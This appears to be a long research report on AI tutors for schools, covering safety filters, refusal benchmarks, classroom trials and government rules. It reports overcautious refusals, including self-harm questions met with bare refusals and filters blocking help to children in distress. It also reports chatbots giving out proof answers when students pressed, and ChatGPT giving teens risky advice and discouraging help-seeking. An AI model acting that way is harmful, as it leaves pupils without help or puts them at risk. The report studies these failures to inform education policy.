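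Two primary-school science teachers described similar problems with chatbots in interviews. One said that pupils "feel very safe because they're just communicating with a chatbot" and ask it things they would never ask an adult, such as how to kiss a girl in secret. Some replies were explicit, and some generated images shocked pupils and teachers. Pupils misused the chatbot far more when they worked alone, because in groups their classmates told the teacher. The other teacher noticed that pranksters soon got bored, which suggests that a dull, consistent refusal may be enough to stop them. Both teachers said they could not read every pupil's chats.

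The pupils who used Rori may have been similar to those who used the Singapore chatbot. But the Singapore chatbot would discuss almost anything, while Rori kept returning to one topic, and a filter has less to flag when a tutor accepts fewer subjects.

### How the system prompt changed refusals

Khoo and colleagues used their findings to build a benchmark of 299 questions, with 49 or 50 in each of six categories: danger, sex, profanity, hate, self-harm and substance use. They adapted real pupils' questions where they could and favoured innocently phrased ones, such as whether microwaving a phone will recharge it. They tested every question on six models under four system prompts and used another model to classify each reply as a refusal or not.

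| System prompt | Average refusal rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistant for children | 10% | 4% to 29% |
| Mathematics tutor for 12-year-olds that guides and does not give answers | 45% | 17% to 71% |
| The same, and answer nothing irrelevant | 79% | 22% to 97% |
| The same, and keep replies safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old | 63% | 19% to 89% |

The second prompt doesn't mention safety, yet it more than quadrupled the average refusal rate. Khoo and colleagues attribute the increase to the pupil's age, but the prompt also limits the tutor to mathematics and tells it not to give answers directly. The third prompt adds only a rule about relevance. Much of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from keeping the tutor on its subject.

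All six models refused less often when the prompt also asked for safe and appropriate replies. The reminder may have led them to answer gently where they would otherwise have declined. The benchmark counts a careful answer as a failure, so a lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean children were less safe. One example of a successful refusal in the judging instructions is a reply that declines to tell someone what to do about feeling sad and suggests a therapist instead.

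### Newer tests of child safety

Benchmarks from 2026 mostly give credit for good answers as well as for refusals. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, scored 13 models from 1 to 5 on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. When nothing indicated that the user was a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. When the system prompt gave the child's age, every model scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98. Some of this gain is nearly automatic, because the scoring rewards language suited to that age.

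Refusal was a common failure in this test. When nothing indicated that the user was a child, 84% of replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. MinorBench's rules would have counted many of those replies as successes.

Knowing the user's age also made models safer in tests by KORA, a project that evaluates AI products for child safety. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios but scored 26 points higher when told it was talking to a child of a specific age. Anthropic's models had a median score of 75%, OpenAI's 55% and Mistral's 13%. Newer models were not always safer, as GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. The average score for handling mental health was only 28%.

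Developers of school tutors normally know which year group the tutor will serve, so they can easily add a content guardrail by stating the pupil's age in the system prompt, and they have little reason not to. Developers of general chatbots have to rely on the age the user gave or estimate it from the user's behaviour.

*EduZone* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which another model posed as a pupil or teacher and hid a harmful aim inside schoolwork. The ten models tested went along with the aim in 30% of single messages and in 54% of conversations where the simulated user adapted to the replies. Overall rates ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 63% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The rate was 30% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 56% for GPT-4o-mini, the older model behind StudyChat. GPT-5.6-Luna mostly avoided harm by offering a safe alternative, whereas Gemma 4, which came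 second, refused more often.

They also tried adding filters in a sample of 260 scenarios. The table gives the share of tests in which the hidden aim still succeeded.

| Kind of harm | No filter | Best general filter overall | Filter given a list of risks in education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 18% | 5% | 4% |
| Bias and hate | 28% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Harmful content | 32% | 6% | 3% |
| Misinformation | 46% | 28% | 13% |
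| Academic misconduct | 54% | 40% | 17% |
| Excessive cognitive load | 73% | 61% | 33% |

General filters thus protected pupils well from harm but did a poor job of protecting their learning. A company that advertises its tutor as "safe" because it uses such a filter may have done little about cheating. But every scenario in the sample had a harmful aim, so a filter that blocked every message would have scored a perfect 0%. The figures don't show how many harmless questions each filter would block.

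All of these tests use invented or simulated children. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* cautions that short conversations miss harms that build over weeks, such as emotional attachment, and that a low score indicates a risk but does not prove harm to any one child.

### Failures in products that pupils use

Digital Futures for Children, a research centre run by the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, describes tests of MagicSchool AI, a product made for schools, in *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025). UK children who reported bullying or suicidal thoughts could receive US helpline numbers, and the chatbot would not engage with a child seeking help until the child had mentioned suicide several times. A filter that blocks the whole subject can cause this kind of failure because it blocks helpful replies as well as harmful ones.

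Other evidence concerns general chatbots that pupils use for homework. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (August 2025) described conversations between ChatGPT and researchers posing as vulnerable 13-year-olds. The chatbot typically warned against risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised advice on it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens a year later, with a tutoring mode and alerts to parents. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, which could explain the missing alerts for some of the test accounts but not all. In weeks of separate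 testing, parent accounts received four alerts, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer the teenager to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists had decided beforehand that it should.

Google's AI search features also did badly, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Researchers used accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds with Google's SafeSearch filter. The features failed on all five severe harms tested, and AI Mode, the conversational feature, completed the homework it was given. Google told Education Week (2026) that the queries were "ambiguous and contrived" and did not reflect how people use search. That is a reasonable objection about how often such failures occur, but even a rare failure can matter a great deal to a child in danger.

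Some families blame chatbots for a child's death. School Library Journal's *Teens, AI, and Mental Health* describes Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents found that it had discouraged him from seeking help. The AI Incident Database lists a lawsuit by the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, who allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene. Courts have yet to test many such allegations, and neither case involves a tutor supplied by a school. But they show why a school can't assume that students will use a chatbot introduced for homework only for homework.

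Filters can also be evaded. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes OpenAI's warning that guardrails are "not foolproof" and adds that the company has admitted they become less reliable in long conversations.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when serious messages are rare. Suppose 1,000 pupils each send a tutor ten messages a day, for a total of 50,000 in a school week. Suppose five of those messages disclose serious danger and the filter catches four.

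false alarms = harmless messages × false-alarm rate

share of alerts that are real = real alerts ÷ (real alerts + false alarms)

If a member of staff needs five minutes to check each alert, the week looks like this:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 42 hours |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4 | 7% | 4.5 hours |
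| 0.01% | 5 | 4 | 44% | 45 minutes |

A filter that correctly passes 99% of harmless messages would need a full-time employee to review its alerts. Only about one alert in 126 would be a real disclosure, so the employee might well start skimming. The school could raise the threshold to reduce alerts, but the filter would then probably miss more than one of the five real disclosures.

At Rori's rate of one false high-risk alert in 54,384 messages, this imaginary school would get about one a week, which is manageable. But a rate based on a single event is unreliable, and the true rate could be several times higher. Rori's conversations also left out most subjects that set off filters, so a biology or history tutor would probably produce more false alerts.

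How much a filter disrupts a pupil's work depends on what happens after it flags a message. Rewording a message takes seconds, but after a high-risk flag, the tutor Rori stopped replying until someone had reviewed the conversation. A pupil wrongly flagged at nine in the evening could lose access to such a tutor for the rest of the night.

### Lessons that a filter may block

Filters screen for sex, violence, drugs and hatred, all of which appear in ordinary lessons. Biology pupils need to ask about reproduction and contraception, and health lessons cover drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. A history pupil may paste in a propaganda text or a slave trader's account and ask what it means. EduZone's curriculum topics include slavery and coerced labour, while its list of harms includes frightening material about violence and abuse. A filter that checks only the words would have difficulty distinguishing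 the lessons from the harmful material.

Researchers also disagree about how to reply well to a child. MinorBench treats even explaining a slur as potentially harmful, because children may start using the word. But a child who has just been called the word has a good reason to ask. If a seven-year-old asks how babies are made, Arif and colleagues want a simple explanation with suitable limits and a suggestion to talk to a trusted adult. Levonian and Henkel raise a harder question, whether it is okay to get pregnant before marriage, and leave open whether a tutor should answer, decline or say that opinions differ. The right reply depends on the pupil's age and local norms, and no single threshold can account for both.

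None of these studies reports how many legitimate lesson questions a filter blocks. A school could easily find out by running a term's worth of real questions from its biology, history and health classes through the filter before pupils use it. If the filter blocks too many, a developer could let teachers unblock certain subjects for certain classes. The choice is easier for a mathematics tutor, which can refuse nearly all off-topic questions with little loss. It still needs an exception for a child in distress, which MinorBench's rule against answering anything irrelevant lacked.

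### Who should see an alert

Alerts can bring help to a child who would not ask an adult for it, but children confide in chatbots partly because no adult is listening. If pupils learn that a tutor reports certain messages, some will send those messages to a chatbot that doesn't, and the school won't see them, even though these are the pupils it most wanted to protect. A strict pedagogical guardrail may similarly send pupils who want answers to ChatGPT.

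Sometimes the parent who would normally be alerted is the person harming the child. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be causing the harm. About a quarter recommended talking to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 31% explicitly suggested an adult outside the situation. In a Common Sense Media test, a tester posing as a teenager with an abusive father warned that contacting him would put her in danger. The testers still counted it as a failure that no alert went to the parent account. In a real case, alerting that parent might have done more harm than sending no alert.

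A trained member of school staff is usually a better person to alert first than a parent or the company. Schools generally have procedures for disclosures of abuse, and often legal duties to report them. Staff at a company may not know the pupil or the local services, and UK children have been given US helplines as a result. But few schools have anyone on duty in the evening, when pupils do their homework.

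A school could limit an alert to the flagged message, a few lines around it and the time, so that the designated person doesn't see the rest of the conversation. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's alerts did not give the time of the conversation, which makes it harder for a parent to judge how urgent the danger is. Privacy from companies is a separate matter and easier to defend, because tracking pupils for advertisers does nothing to keep them safe. Digital Futures for Children found that MagicSchool AI enabled tracking cookies by default for users as young as 12, which exposed them to advertisers from adult websites.

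Pupils should also know about alerts in advance. Rori's notice about human review appeared only after a pupil had written something serious. A warning at the start would be fairer, but it might discourage some pupils from writing at all, and none of these studies measured this effect.

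## Guarded tutors in large school and university trials

A guarded tutor has to teach as well as withhold answers and filter content, but most trials that tested this lasted only a few hours or lessons. In several larger trials, hundreds or thousands of students used AI tutors in ordinary courses, mostly for weeks or whole terms. The results range from gains of about 0.3 standard deviations to no detectable benefit in exams, and in one university trial students did worse with AI. Researchers compared these tutors with ordinary teaching or other software rather than with an open chatbot. The trials can therefore show whether students do better with a guarded tutor than without one, but not how much of the difference comes from the guardrail.

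### Remedial mathematics in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who are behind in mathematics attend daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in these sessions. As a pedagogical guardrail, the tutor offered hints, questions and step-by-step prompts but did not supply answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and practice software without a chatbot.

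The programme raised scores on the district's standard mathematics test by about 0.06 SD per school year over the two years, but this estimate was not statistically significant. The separate estimates were 0.02 SD for the first year and 0.08 SD for the second. The second-year effect was statistically significant, but the difference between the years could easily be due to chance.

These averages include pupils who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. The second-year effect is 0.14 SD when scaled up to represent a pupil who attended all year. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, treats this as the main result in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The scaling assumes that the programme did nothing for pupils after they left the sessions, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some benefit.

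Little of the gain seems to have come from the AI. Pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, which Oreopoulos and Low cite, were 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. Pupils who mastered more skills improved more on the test, but among pupils with similar mastery, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better. The trial can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises, because the chosen grades got both at once.

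Pupils also used the tutor very little. The researchers matched messages to exercises for 563 pupils in the second year. Of these pupils, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of practice days. Even in exercise sessions where they made a mistake, the median pupil sent a message only 17% of the time.

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
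| A number or short phrase in reply to its question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the task | 9.3% |

The large share of bare answers may mean that pupils were making little effort, but a tutor that keeps asking questions will mostly get short answers even from cooperative pupils.

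A second experiment in the same district tried to help pupils learn more from their mistakes. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned over 6,000 middle-school pupils to practise on the NUMI platform with or without AI support. They also varied whether pupils had to show mastery before moving on. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they answered more accurately. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to answer correctly.

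On a test one week later, the gains were small. The best results came from combining AI with the mastery rule, but these were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material the pupils had practised. The two effects may have partly cancelled out, since pupils who understood each mistake better also saw fewer problems. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe the help after mistakes as structured, but don't specify in their abstract whether the tutor could give the answer. Their experiment is better evidence about when a tutor should help than about what it should withhold.

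### Lessons built around a tutor in Sierra Leone

Pupils in a trial in Sierra Leone used a tutor far more because their teachers made it part of the lesson. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI describe a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 government-supported schools. They randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning, a teaching mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had ordinary lessons. All the teachers received the same training, so the training can't explain the difference in results.

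In each lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, the class discussed what they had learned, and the teacher summed up. Teachers also wrote opening prompts for the pupils.

The tutor mostly guided pupils, asking leading questions in 76.4% of its messages and giving direct solutions in 2.1%. Only 5.0% of conversations were mainly attempts to get direct answers, so the tutor gave few solutions partly because pupils seldom asked for them. Pupils have little reason to demand the answer when they sit beside a classmate, with a teacher in the room and no homework to hand in.

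Classes with the tutor scored 0.258 SD higher on a mathematics test that an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, designed and scored. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could range from negligible to very large. According to attendance records, 69% of pupils in these classes used Gemini for at least the 12 hours the researchers had requested, and the average was about 15 hours.

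Some classes logged more than double the requested hours. Four 45-minute mathematics lessons a week add up to only 24 hours over eight weeks, so these classes either gave up all their ordinary mathematics lessons or took time from elsewhere. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra time on mathematics.

Stronger pupils benefited more, with the effect growing by 0.195 SD for each SD that a pupil started above the average. By a rough calculation, a pupil who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below would gain about 0.06 SD. The LearnLM team suspects that low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers hold weaker pupils back. A tutor that teaches through written questions may be especially hard for a pupil who reads poorly, though the trial did not compare it with one that simply explained.

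The control classes had neither the devices nor the new lesson format. *Teaching with Gemini* presents the intervention as a combination of lesson structure, teachers, work in pairs and AI, and the results support using that combination. They don't show that pupils would gain as much from using the same tutor on their own, or that an open chatbot would have done worse in the same lessons.

### Mixed results in university courses

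The proof-course trial that varied when students got AI support involved 153 students at Carnegie Mellon University. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* describes a tutor with two parts. One was a chatbot instructed to use Socratic questions and partial hints, and to avoid giving final answers or complete proof steps. The other was a feedback page where students had to submit a written proof to get comments on it. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the students to get access to both parts after the first midterm exam and the rest after the second. Of the 75 students with early access, 59 used at least one part before the other group got access.

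Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points out of 100. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, those with early access scored an estimated 2.47 points lower after adjustment for their first midterm scores. That difference was not statistically significant, but the interval from −5.60 to +0.66 makes any substantial exam benefit unlikely and is consistent with a moderate loss.

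A student who kept asking could get the main steps of a proof from the chatbot despite its guardrail. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, an earlier paper on the same trial, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) checked 80 random sessions and judged that the chatbot had followed its instruction to withhold answers in every one. But the later paper includes a conversation in which a student answered guiding questions with "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer". The chatbot supplied first a substitution and then a factorisation, the main steps of the proof. Both findings can be true if the checkers looked only for complete answers.

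A tutor that withholds the answer can also give a wrong hint. One student was counting the five-card hands with exactly two jacks and had chosen three different ranks for the other cards. That method misses hands in which any of the other three cards share a rank, so it gives 84,480 hands instead of 103,776. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, told the student that the method might count too many. Current leading models would probably avoid this mistake, but a student can't easily check a hint when the tutor withholds the working behind it.

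The researchers recommend against open-ended chatbots as tutors and prefer tools that respond to a student's own attempt. Their evidence is suggestive at best. After everyone had access, every 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about 3 points lower, while use of the feedback page was not associated with lower scores. But students chose which part to use, and the researchers never tested the feedback page alone.

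In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a randomized trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), university students did worse with AI tutoring built into their courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* cites it among studies in which students performed worse with generic chatbots or centrally designed tools, but doesn't specify whether the trial's tutor withheld answers. The result would suggest that a pedagogical guardrail isn't always enough to protect learning if the tutor did withhold them, and would otherwise resemble the harm from the open chatbot in the Turkish trial.

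The 19-university trial itself had a much better outcome. Instructors designed their own AI tools for 55 classes with 7,200 students, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to introduce its tool immediately or wait at least a term. They compared each class's exam results with its results from earlier years, counting only supervised exams taken without AI. The tools raised scores by 0.26 SD in the analysis of class averages and by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students.

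Most of these instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Nineteen classes had coaching chatbots that used some form of Socratic questioning. Instructors also built simulations, role-play exercises and practice tests, and the average class combined three kinds of use. The trial was too small to show which of these raised scores. Some limits also failed. One instructor rewrote the prompt several times, but the chatbot "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

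The researchers credit the gain to instructors' control over the tools, and contrast it with losses from tools that others had imposed. That is plausible, since an instructor can notice a bad prompt and fix it within days. But the trials they compare had different students, subjects and measures, and the instructors had volunteered to redesign their courses. The researchers also excluded classes whose exams did not reliably prevent AI use. That was sensible, but they decided it only after the trial had started, so readers have to take the decision partly on trust.

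### A person approving each message

Human supervision is another kind of guardrail. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* tested it with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The pupils used Eedi, a mathematics platform with short units of multiple-choice questions. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform provided either a pre-written hint or an online chat with a tutor.

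In each chat, the platform randomly assigned the pupil either a human tutor or LearnLM, Google's teaching model, supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM had instructions to use Socratic questions to lead pupils to find their own mistake. It also received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so, like the Turkish guarded tutor, it didn't have to diagnose the mistake unaided.

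LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The supervisors sent 74.4% of them unchanged and edited or replaced the other 926, sometimes only to remove an emoji. Half of the edits changed 59 characters or fewer. Besides slowing or ending a line of questioning, supervisors adjusted the tone in 19.5% of edits. One supervisor liked to greet pupils they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats.

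After the trial, the supervisors reviewed the edited messages and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The researchers divide the five errors by all 3,617 drafts and report a rate of 0.1%. But the review excluded drafts that supervisors had approved unchanged, so it would have missed any errors they had overlooked. Even if the supervisors caught every harmful draft, finding none in 3,617 is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,200. At that rate, there could be dozens of harmful messages a week in a school whose pupils exchange tens of thousands with a tutor.

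| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, straight after the help | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question on the topic after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because the question was new and pupils answered it before getting any help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors there was 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers describe this advantage as clear, although the interval includes zero, and put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. LearnLM's advantage over written hints is much more certain. All of these results come from single multiple-choice questions answered soon after the help. A pupil could also have had a human tutor in one unit and LearnLM in the next, which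 may make their effects harder to separate.

No pupil in the trial received an unsupervised reply from LearnLM, so the trial doesn't support the conclusion in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". Measuring what the supervisors added would have required a third kind of chat, with LearnLM working alone. The supervisors changed a quarter of the drafts, mostly for pace and tone, so LearnLM alone might have been just as accurate but have frustrated more pupils.

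Supervision may cost less than ordinary tutoring. In a survey, 82.4% of the tutors said the most useful feature was supporting several pupils at once. But a tutor with more chats open has less time to check each draft, and one who approves three out of four drafts unchanged may start approving the rest without reading them properly. A two-month trial of 17 expert tutors is too short to show whether this happens.

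Tutor CoPilot leaves a human tutor in charge of the conversation and suggests three replies, which the tutor can choose from, edit or regenerate. Stanford SCALE describes a 2024 trial of the tool among 1,000 primary-school pupils. Pupils whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of weaker or less experienced tutors. Tutors with the tool were also more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, so the AI seems to have improved their teaching as well as saving them effort.

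### Why pupils seldom use guarded tutors

The results in Tennessee may have been weak because pupils avoided a tutor that wouldn't give them answers, Khanmigo, or because they rarely seek help from any tutor. A school that believes the first explanation might loosen the guardrail, while one that believes the second would do better to build the tutor into its lessons.

The logs fit the second explanation better. If refusals were the main problem, pupils should have asked for answers often, at least at first. But in most sessions with a mistake they asked for nothing, and requests for the answer were only part of the minimal category, which made up 12.6% of messages. Pupils could have stopped asking because they had learned to expect a refusal. However, among those still attending, chats stayed at about 2.6 a week from autumn to spring, which doesn't suggest growing disillusionment, although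 practice time rose over the same months.

The effort of opening the chat doesn't explain the low use either. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically soon after an exercise page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for keen pupils, but "most students don't use it that way".

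Other tutoring software has had the same difficulty. According to The Hechinger Report, well-designed tutoring programs that predated chatbots raised achievement, but many students didn't want to use them. LA School Report describes a study of another AI tutoring program in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, though schools had expected two 30-minute sessions. One instructor in the 19-university trial found that even with a tool built for their own students, "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once".

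Still, guardrails probably put some pupils off. One Tennessee pupil told Khanmigo to just give the answer, because the question was already marked wrong and there was no point in redoing it. The Eedi supervisors often had to step in when the tutor asked pupils too many questions, and university students have made similar complaints about strict Socratic tutors. Pupils in the Tennessee sessions would probably have written to an open chatbot more often. But if most of the extra messages had asked for answers, as in the Turkish trial, pupils could have used the chatbot more and learned less.

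Pupils did use guarded tutors when they didn't have to start the conversation themselves. In Sierra Leone the teacher started it, and on Eedi the platform opened a chat after a wrong answer. This suggests that a pedagogical guardrail doesn't by itself stop pupils from using a tutor, though both cases had other attractions. In Sierra Leone, pupils got to use tablets or computers in class. On Eedi, Oreopoulos and Low note, the platform presented the tutor to pupils as human.

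To separate the two explanations, a trial would have to offer guarded and open versions of the same tutor in the same supervised sessions, then test pupils without the tutor. Khan Academy has redesigned Khanmigo to start helping automatically during practice, but the change came too late for the Tennessee trial. More use may not be enough to improve learning. In a trial of a reading platform at US elementary schools, which Oreopoulos and Low cite, human tutors encouraged pupils to use the software more, but reading scores did not improve.

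## What governments and companies require of tutors in schools

Few schools can run a trial before they choose a tutor, so most accept limits set by a government, a school district or a supplier. By December 2026, England had detailed standards for pedagogical guardrails, content guardrails and access limits, but they were guidance rather than law. In the United States, the main limits came from contracts and from individual districts' restrictions. The makers of general chatbots had added study modes that guide students towards an answer, but students could usually turn them off.

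### England's standards for AI products

The Department for Education (DfE) first published safety standards for generative AI products in January 2025. A year later it added sections on pupils' cognitive, emotional and social development, on mental health and on manipulation. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, links many of the additions to a consultation with students. Under the expanded standards, *Generative AI* (DfE, 2026), products for pupils should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. A tutor should first ask the pupil to try a first step or explain what they understand, then give hints, and then give more detail. It should show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt".

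Suppose a pupil asks for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, a problem from the Turkish trial. A tutor that meets the standards might ask for the slope of the given line, correct a wrong answer, and give the whole solution once the pupil has tried to write the equation. This approach is milder than the Turkish tutor's absolute ban on giving answers and closer to that of the Harvard tutor, which delayed them. It also lets a stuck pupil see the solution instead of facing the repeated questions that frustrated students elsewhere. But the department doesn't define a genuine attempt, and a tutor could easily mistake a guess for one.

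The rule on worked examples is more doubtful. Beginners can learn a lot from a complete example, as adults did from ChatGPT's worked solutions in Pardos and Bhandari's experiment. The department allows exceptions "in specific cases", but the only one it names is reviewing prior knowledge, when pupils probably need a worked example least.

Products should also report to teachers how often pupils hand their thinking over to the AI. Signs of this include pasting text into an answer box, accepting a long auto-complete suggestion and clicking a button to reveal a solution. In the programming lab with the "See Solution" button, the report would have counted everyone who clicked, including students who had already solved the task. To know whether a pupil was checking their own answer or copying the solution, a teacher would need to see what the pupil did before clicking.

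Under the broader content standards, filters should work throughout a conversation, in several languages, on images and misspelled words, and on pupils' own phones when they use a school account. A school must enter the contact details of its safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, before the product is activated. High-risk alerts then go to that person "within an agreed timescale", which could leave an evening message unread until morning.

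Some of the listed signs of distress, such as references to depression or paranoia and sudden increases in use at night, will also be common in ordinary schoolwork. A pupil writing about Macbeth's paranoia the night before a deadline would show both. The department expects filters to take account of context and wants reports that don't overburden staff, but its filtering standards set no maximum rate of false alarms or missed messages. Two suppliers could therefore both describe their filters as effective and reliable while missing very different numbers of disclosures.

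The department also expects time limits by default. When a pupil reaches a hard limit, the product should end the session and stay locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. None of the trials described so far tested such a limit on children, and the hint budgets and delays that researchers tried with adults showed no clear benefit. But the department presents time limits mainly as protection against emotional dependence, so a trial that measured only learning wouldn't settle whether they are worthwhile.

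### How anyone knows whether a product complies

SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, describes the 2025 version of the standards as non-statutory. Some of the requirements overlap with laws that bind suppliers, such as data protection law, and the Online Safety Act covers AI services that search live websites or let users share content. But a supplier doesn't break the law if its tutor gives students full solutions.

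In practice, suppliers can assess themselves. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which says 2,300 schools use its platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard. The company says the filtering standards don't apply because pupils don't use the product. A school can use such a table to decide what to ask about, but it isn't an independent test. Davies suspects that many tools already in schools don't yet meet the new sections.

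The meaning of the standards is also still being worked out. AIEOU's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined examples of products and conversations that illustrate them, for a resource the University of Oxford's Department of Education is developing with the DfE. The government's EdTech Testbeds may provide more useful evidence. According to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026), they will test technologies in real schools for their effects on workload, inclusion and what pupils learn.

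### What the minister said in November 2026

On 17 November 2026, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported education minister Paul Waugh's response to a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots" and to concerns about "potential harm" in schools. The exchange probably took place the previous afternoon, when MPs questioned the education secretary, Lucy Powell, and her ministers in the Commons. Whittaker's *Live blog* (2026) covered that session for Schools Week.

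The headline is a paraphrase and does not make clear whether Waugh meant general chatbots such as ChatGPT or every chatbot, including tutors made for schools. The second meaning would contradict the department's policy, because its standards list "personal tutors and chatbots" among the educational uses they cover, and it had announced trials of AI tutoring tools. The tools could reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in years 9 and 10 (roughly ages 13 to 15) within two years, according to *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026). The government also set out proposals that cover AI tutoring tools a week before the statement, according to *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026).

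The statement therefore most likely concerned general chatbots without protections for pupils. That would also fit Waugh's earlier remarks, reported in Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026). On 3 November he said that schools want to be certain the products they buy are safe, and that the government was working on a code of practice. Either way, a minister's remark doesn't by itself ban anything or change the standards.

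A head teacher who saw only the November headline might still reasonably cancel a guarded tutor that the department's own standards allow. In September, the Commons education committee heard that school leaders were struggling to keep up with AI, and Tes ran the headline *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026).

Kenney reports that human tutors wanted the department to consult them before it introduced AI tutoring, because they feared that the tools would lack human oversight and put pupils at risk. The closest evidence on oversight comes from the supervised chats on Eedi, where a person approved every message. An alert to a safeguarding lead provides much less oversight, since it does nothing about an AI tutor that frustrates a pupil or gives a wrong hint.

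### American contracts and moratoriums

The US federal government has encouraged AI in classrooms. In August 2026 the education secretary, Linda McMahon, said it could transform learning, though *Are kids “guinea pigs for chatbots”?* (Smith, 2026) notes that evidence of its effectiveness remains limited. School districts have imposed the restrictions, often under pressure from parents.

In September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing AI in elementary and middle schools, according to Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*. Los Angeles then announced restrictions for students of all ages. Parents in New York had demanded a moratorium on AI in classrooms in 2025. One of them, Kelly Clancy, had become alarmed when her son, then in fourth grade, told her that AI reading assessments were replacing physical books.

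A week later, Microsoft agreed to ten safety and privacy principles written by the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union. School districts can add them to their existing contracts. The principles bar Microsoft from training AI models on student or educator data and from offering "companion-style" chatbots designed to create emotional attachment. Microsoft must report data breaches within 72 hours, and a district can end the contract and seek damages if the company breaks the terms. About two dozen districts had expressed interest by December, and Anthropic has since adopted the same principles.

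Microsoft published guidance on 2 December that explains to parents how schools use its AI tools and what controls educators have. Clancy called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that failed to address AI's effects on students' learning and well-being. The terms that Keierleber describes support her criticism about learning, since they deal with data, emotional attachment and what happens after a breach of contract, and none of them would stop a chatbot from writing a pupil's essay. Her verdict on well-being seems too harsh, because the ban on companion-style chatbots addresses one of the risks that worry parents most.

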